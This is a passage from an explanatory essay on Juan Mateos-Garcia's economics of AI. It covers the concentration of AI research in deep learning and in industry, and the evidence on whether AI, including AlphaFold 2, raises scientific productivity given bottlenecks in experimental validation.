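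The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Across 188 organisations, companies again tended to have a narrower research focus after adjusting for how much they published, but only three of the twelve estimates based on concentration and the Rao-Stirling index were clearly different from zero. Some famous universities, including MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, were also among the narrowest. These universities collaborate most with companies, so the divide may be as much between a well-connected elite and the rest as between business and academia.

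Company papers received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic and year. Klinger and colleagues suspected that companies were steering the field this way, but they did not test whether researchers who cite or work with companies go on to do narrower research.

### Researchers who moved to industry

Companies can also influence research by hiring the people who do it. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, followed the careers of 60,701 AI researchers through the affiliations on their papers. About 8 percent moved from academia to industry. The flow was largest from elite institutions: a quarter of the job moves by AI researchers at the five top-ranked ones led to a company, often Google. (Mateos-Garcia later went to work for Google's AI laboratory himself.)

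Deep learning researchers were about 76 percent more likely than other researchers to move to a company in a given year. The gap shrinks to about 19 percent once the model includes citations, number of papers and professional connections. So companies were mostly hiring highly cited people, many of whom worked on deep learning.

Jurowetzki and colleagues then paired each mover with a similar researcher who stayed. Movers rose about 8 percentage points in the citation ranking relative to their partners, then fell by about 0.7 points a year. At that rate, the advantage would disappear in about a decade. The researchers interpret this as a sign that AI knowledge is becoming private. That seems doubtful, because if the movers' work was cited more for ten years, other scientists were still reading it.

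The better case for a loss rests on things that citations don't measure, such as teaching and the freedom to criticise. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises research by Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin, who counted 221 professors at North American universities taking industry jobs between 2004 and 2018. At universities that lost more tenured professors, fewer students went on to found AI companies, and a one-standard-deviation increase in departures cut the number by 13 percent. On the freedom to criticise, Jurowetzki and colleagues open with the example of Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models.

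### Scale, free-riding and lock-in

Mateos-Garcia and Klinger argue that economies of scale are one of two forces pushing researchers towards the same technique. Graphics chips, developed for video games, happened to suit neural networks. Once deep learning started to work, companies paid for more chips, data and software, and students learned the skills to use them. This made the next deep learning project cheaper. A rival technique might be better in principle but still be the wrong choice for a researcher who needs results this year, because nobody has built the equipment for it.

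The other force is free-riding, which also discourages firms from experimenting with AI. Suppose a laboratory could spend £5 million on an unfashionable technique that has a one in ten chance of a breakthrough worth £100 million. The expected benefit is £10 million, twice the cost. But if rivals would copy the breakthrough and leave the laboratory with only a fifth of its value, the laboratory expects to earn just £2 million, so it is rational to decline. Companies have stronger reasons than universities to avoid such techniques, because they need returns sooner and already own the data and computers that deep learning requires.

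The danger is lock-in, because by the time a technology's drawbacks are obvious, its alternatives may have no equipment, trained people or customers. Klinger and colleagues cite nuclear power, where early military demand led the industry to settle on a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use.

Mateos-Garcia and Klinger therefore want governments to fund more diverse AI research. They argue that diversity provides alternatives if the leading technique disappoints, serves users whom that technique suits badly, and supplies ideas to combine. For example, AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, combined deep learning with an older method of searching through possible moves. They propose giving universities more research money, computing power and data, providing long-term funding for techniques outside deep learning, and creating benchmarks that measure energy use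 as well as accuracy.

They acknowledge that officials also want quick results, know less about an obscure technique than the scientists asking them to fund it, and have small budgets compared with those of technology companies. The budget gap has probably widened. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a rate few public research budgets could match.

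### But deep learning paid off

One objection is that researchers crowded into deep learning because it was the best idea available. The large language models that companies concentrated on turned out to be useful for far more than search and advertising. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger had conceded that concentration might simply save effort on dead ends. They answered that putting nearly everything into one family of techniques is risky, which is true, but they had no estimate of the losses from reduced diversity.

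They worried that some sectors had too little data for deep learning to serve them well, and gave education as an example. That example has held up poorly, since general models don't need a large dataset from each school. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that educational tasks made up 12.4 percent of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in August 2025, up from 9.3 percent about eight months earlier.

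The history of deep learning also offers them some support. Its central training method, backpropagation, was a mathematical curiosity for decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. A funder who backed only the leading technique of those years would not have funded it. This is a good argument for continuing to fund a few unfashionable ideas, which is fairly cheap, but a much weaker one for steering large numbers of researchers away from something that works.

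There may also be useful diversity within deep learning. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI built Olmo 3.1 Think, a model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4. According to Stanford HAI, it does about as well on several benchmarks, mainly because its developers chose the training data carefully. Grok 4 is clearly better on some tests, though. On a 2025 mathematics competition, it scored 93 percent and an Olmo 3 model scored 78. Still, Olmo is the kind of leaner research that Gebru and her co-authors said the race to build bigger models was crowding out, and it came from outside the big companies.

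The claim that the narrowing of AI research was harmful remains unproven. Nobody can observe what the same money would have produced if spent on other techniques, and the dominant technique has kept improving.

### Who makes AI, and who gains from it?

The evidence that a few companies dominate the development of AI is much stronger now than when Mateos-Garcia was at Nesta. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together account for 42. The research organisation Epoch AI picked the models by hand, but the imbalance is too large for that to change the conclusion much.

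Research papers show almost the opposite pattern, with universities publishing 68 percent of AI papers in 2024 and companies 11 percent. Papers solely from companies made up 19 of the 100 most-cited in 2022 but only 6 in 2024. Companies may have lost some influence over other researchers, but they are probably also publishing less of their important research. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. Counting papers, as the Nesta studies did, would now miss much of the research companies do.

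The 2018 map is still largely accurate by country. The United States produced 50 of the notable models in 2025, China 30, South Korea 5 and Europe 2. China publishes the most AI papers. Its number among the 100 most-cited rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024, while the American number fell from 64 to 46. Stanford HAI reports that more governments are trying to build their own AI capacity.

However, a place doesn't have to develop AI to gain from it. A firm in Lagos can rent a model developed in California. Use is also less concentrated than development. Appel and colleagues found that the United States accounted for 21.6 percent of Claude conversations, well below its share of notable models. Rich countries still use Claude far more for their size. Singapore's use per working-age person was about 4.6 times the world average, and Nigeria's was 0.2 times. Appel and colleagues warn that AI could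 widen the gap between rich and poor countries if the productivity gains are larger where people use it more. Their data cover only conversations with one company's chatbot, and don't measure how much anyone earned or saved as a result.

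## Does he think AI can raise the productivity of science?

In November 2024, Mateos-Garcia wrote on Bluesky that AI for science "could be more impactful than chatbots". That would follow if AI turned out to be an invention of a method of invention. He was introducing *A new golden age of discovery*, an essay he wrote with four Google DeepMind colleagues, and he summarised it "from an econ / social sci lens". Two months later he gave a new example of the needle-in-a-haystack argument, saying that AI can help biologists search all possible protein designs for one that neutralises venom.

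He thinks AI can make science more productive. His later work with other economists adds the large condition that laboratories must be able to test what AI comes up with.

### The case for a golden age

Griffin and colleagues start from a slowdown. The scientific workforce of the United States has grown more than sevenfold in half a century, yet the progress one would expect from all those people has slowed. Scientists have more literature to master and more complicated experiments to run. The essay describes five ways AI could help:

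- Knowledge: language models can search and summarise the literature. A DeepMind team used Google's model Gemini to extract data from the most relevant of 200,000 papers within a day.
- Data: AI can label existing data and generate more. At least a third of microbial proteins lack a reliable description of what they do, and AI can predict it.
- Experiments: predictions can show which experiments are worth running. The model AlphaMissense sorted 89 percent of 71 million possible genetic variants into likely harmful and likely harmless.
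- Models: AI can simulate systems that are too complex for traditional equations, such as the weather.
- Solutions: a chemist designing a small-molecule drug has more than 10⁶⁰ options, and AI can pick out promising ones.

Griffin and colleagues think AI is much better suited to problems with a huge number of possible answers, plenty of data and a clear way to score each answer. Predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 does, met all three conditions. Journals had long required biologists to deposit the structures they found in a public database, and a competition had tested predictions against unpublished structures since 1994. Finding one structure by experiment can take years and cost about $100,000, while AlphaFold's database offers 200 million predictions for free. But the model learned from structures that had been found by experiment. The essay's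 other conditions for success include computing power, teams that really combine disciplines, and tools that scientists without much computing experience can use. These conditions apply Mateos-Garcia's earlier argument about complementary investment to laboratories.

The essay covers risks to creativity, reliability, understanding, equity and the environment. Griffin and colleagues expect AI to be a net benefit in all five, though they think this will be harder for equity and creativity. They often argue that science already has the problem and that AI might help to fix it. For example, language models make up citations, but AI can also detect faked images. Both points are true, but they don't show which effect is larger.

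They make four proposals to governments. The first is a public list of important problems that suit AI, backed by a global fund and modelled on the 23 problems David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. The second is an international network to find and fill gaps in scientific data, and the third is introductory AI courses for every postgraduate science student. The fourth is quick studies of how scientists use AI, along with trials of new kinds of research institution.

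One source that Griffin and colleagues used turned out to be unreliable. Their essay originally linked in three places to a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, who reported that an AI tool had greatly increased discoveries at a large materials laboratory. They used it to argue that senior scientists were critical for judging which of an AI model's suggestions were viable. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the paper's data or findings. Griffin and colleagues removed the reference that month and admitted that they had missed the warning signs. Little of their argument depended on the paper, but it had seemed to measure how much more a laboratory discovers when it uses an AI model. That is harder to find out than what a model can do, which is what most of their other examples show.

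### What scientists said in 2026

Mateos-Garcia helped collect better evidence by leading a study with the economists Mihai Codreanu of Google and Alex Imas. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas, Mateos-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) combined about 15 million interactions with Gemini, an inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models and a survey of 637 researchers in the US and UK. The counts of models and researchers come from Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

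Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and scientific occupations accounted for a larger share of Gemini use than of employment. Use was concentrated in certain countries, but it rose with the size of a country's scientific workforce, so the concentration partly reflects where scientists live.

The scientists used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues describe specialised models and language models as complements, because scientists use them for different tasks. A biologist might get a protein's shape from a specialised model and then ask a language model for code to compare it with other shapes. This is consistent with their description but doesn't establish it, because people can use two tools for different jobs without either making the other more valuable. According to Stanford HAI, most AI models for science come from universities and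 government institutions, unlike general-purpose models.

On average, the scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. If a scientist works 45 hours a week (my assumption, but a similar figure would give a similar result), the same work now takes about 38 hours, leaving time for about 18 percent more.

Scientists spend some of the time they save checking AI outputs. Codreanu told the journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that nearly nine in ten of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and that 46 percent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved don't already account for this checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it gains about 13 percent.

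These are the scientists' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how long a task would have taken without a tool. Hall also points out that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may overrepresent frequent AI users.

Google has an interest in the answer too. Fifteen of the 18 authors list an affiliation with Google or Google DeepMind, the usage data come from Google's own products, and Google's *Gemini for Science* tools are for these same customers. Outsiders can't easily repeat an analysis of private conversations. But some of the results are awkward for a company that sells AI. For instance, about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

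Researchers at OpenAI, a competitor with a similar interest, found a similar pattern of use. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on the company's plan for academics. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use, and scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of requests. In the paper's survey, 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but people who have signed up for ChatGPT are likely to be optimistic about it.

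### The validation bottleneck

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 44 percent of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved downstream over the previous two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41 percent said the backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In this validation bottleneck, the time and cost of testing hypotheses and checking AI results limit how much science gets done.

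In an invented project, a team needs 60 days for computation and 40 for an experiment. If AI makes the computation *s* times faster, the number of days the project takes is:

60 / *s* + 40

With computation three times faster, the project takes 60 days instead of 100. It can never take less than 40 days, however fast the computation gets. Once the project is down to 60 days, halving the experiment would save as much time as eliminating the computation.

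AI can also help scientists choose better experiments. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and one in ten is right. If AI starts suggesting 30 a month, the backlog grows by 20 a month and the laboratory still makes one discovery. But if AI also helps it choose, so that three in ten tests succeed, it makes three discoveries with the same number of tests. Science can therefore become more productive even while the backlog grows. Whether that is happening depends on the quality of the hypotheses, which Codreanu told Gamble the study did not measure.

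Robots could speed up the experiments themselves. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far do mostly certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. AI agents will probably increase the number of experiments waiting to be run. Google DeepMind describes researchers handing literature searches and analyses to agents that finish in minutes instead of hours or days.

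### Does mathematics escape it?

Computers can largely check results in mathematics. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from the earlier ones. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues cited DeepMind systems that had solved four of six problems from a high-school olympiad. AI has since solved open research problems. But to check an AI prediction about what a protein does, a biologist still has to make the protein and test it in a living system.

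If a mathematical project takes 95 days of reasoning and five days of human checking, AI could make it up to 20 times faster, compared with two and a half times for the laboratory project. The human checking is still needed because a computer can approve a proof of the wrong statement, so somebody has to confirm that the formal version means what mathematicians intended. Someone also has to read or translate the many proofs written in ordinary prose. Mathematicians then have to understand the result well enough to build on it, which could become the new bottleneck if AI produces proofs faster than they can read them.

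Other computational fields are somewhere in between. They can test many hypotheses without a laboratory, but Codreanu told Gamble that they still need computing power, good data and sometimes expensive simulations.

### What happened after AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2 is a better test than a survey because its accuracy surprised biologists, and economists can count what those biologists did next. The most favourable evaluation is the Innovation Growth Lab's *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), which compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, the study of protein shapes. Those who built on it submitted 45 to 49 percent more experimental structures to the public database, but published only 2.5 percent more papers. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as others to be cited in clinical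 articles, though the researchers who built on it saw no such increase.

Google DeepMind supported this evaluation, and the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the methods, analysis and report. The lab is part of Nesta, and Richardson has co-written work with Mateos-Garcia. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the work "an independent analysis" and reports an increase of over 40 percent in "novel" structures, but the evaluation's figure is for all experimental structures. None of this makes the results wrong. A bigger problem is that productive researchers may have adopted AlphaFold 2 sooner, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out.

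Two studies by university economists, who thank Mateos-Garcia for his comments or insights, are less encouraging. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the total rate at which biologists determine protein structures by experiment had hardly changed. They then compared proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold 2, for which its predictions provided new information, with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. Early drug research showed no similar shift, although the data are noisy and leave out much of the work that companies keep private.

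In *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, Mohnen and Gans (2026) compared proteins by how much of their structure AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. For fully covered proteins, experimental submissions rose by 41 percent. All of the growth came from further work on proteins that biologists had already mapped. The first structures they produced of unmapped proteins tended to be closer to known ones.

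These findings conflict less than they seem to. The 41 percent is relative to proteins with poorer predictions, so it can reflect laboratories moving their effort while the total stays the same. A biologist with a good prediction can also study what an unfamiliar protein does without first determining its structure, so research can spread to new proteins even if the work of determining structures doesn't. The findings do conflict on novelty, since Ampudia Vicente and Richardson associate AlphaFold 2 with more unusual structures, while Mohnen and Gans find fewer new kinds of fold.

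If Mohnen and Gans are right, the next generation of models will have less varied data to learn from. A laboratory that maps an unusual protein pays the whole cost, while much of the benefit goes to whoever trains those models. Mateos-Garcia described this free-riding problem at Nesta, and public funding for mapping such proteins would be a natural remedy.

### Safer questions or more creative ones?

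Studies of science as a whole also have mixed findings. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) examined over a million publications and found that papers using AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. Its measures of creativity combine novelty with citations, so the popularity of AI as a topic may explain part of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who use AI are individually more successful, while science as a whole covers a narrower range of topics.

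Both could be true. If a hundred biologists each apply image recognition to their own subject, every paper may combine ideas that rarely appear together, but all hundred biologists are now working on questions that suit image recognition.

Studies can also easily overestimate how much research uses AI. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, read the text around citations to see whether scientists had used a model or only mentioned it. They found that 1.5 percent of papers in 2024 used or customised a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Counting citations alone overstates adoption by 160 percent, so 100 papers that use a model would look like 260. The AlphaFold 2 evaluation also infers use from citations, which is a reason to treat it with caution. The 1.5 percent is much lower than the share of scientists who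 use AI every day, partly because the survey came two years later and partly because few people cite a chatbot they used to edit their writing.

### From faster research to economic growth

A confirmed discovery still has to become a product and spread through the economy before national productivity rises. AlphaFold 2 seems to have sped up some basic research without yet having a clear effect on drug development. Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* suggests this may be because five years is too short to see applications, or because predicting structures is only a small part of the work. A new drug also needs clinical trials, and faster computers don't shorten the time it takes to see how a patient's disease progresses.

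One reason to expect larger effects is that any number of people can use the same idea, so one good discovery can raise productivity in thousands of firms. As a rough calculation, suppose new ideas normally raise productivity by 1 percent a year, and the reported time savings make every researcher 18 percent more productive, with no delays or bottlenecks later on. Growth then rises to 1.18 percent a year, and after ten years the economy is about 1.8 percent larger than it would have been. That is worth a lot of money, but it is a generous estimate of what time savings alone can do.

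Much faster growth would require AI to take over more of the research process, including choosing and running experiments. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate of at most 0.9 percent extra GDP over ten years with a thought experiment by Chad Jones, in which AI replaces human innovators and growth reaches perhaps 10 percent a year. Codreanu and colleagues think the outcome will depend on how research tasks fit together and on investment in removing bottlenecks. A government whose scientists already have good AI tools might therefore do more good by spending its next pound on a laboratory or a clinical trial than on another AI subscription.
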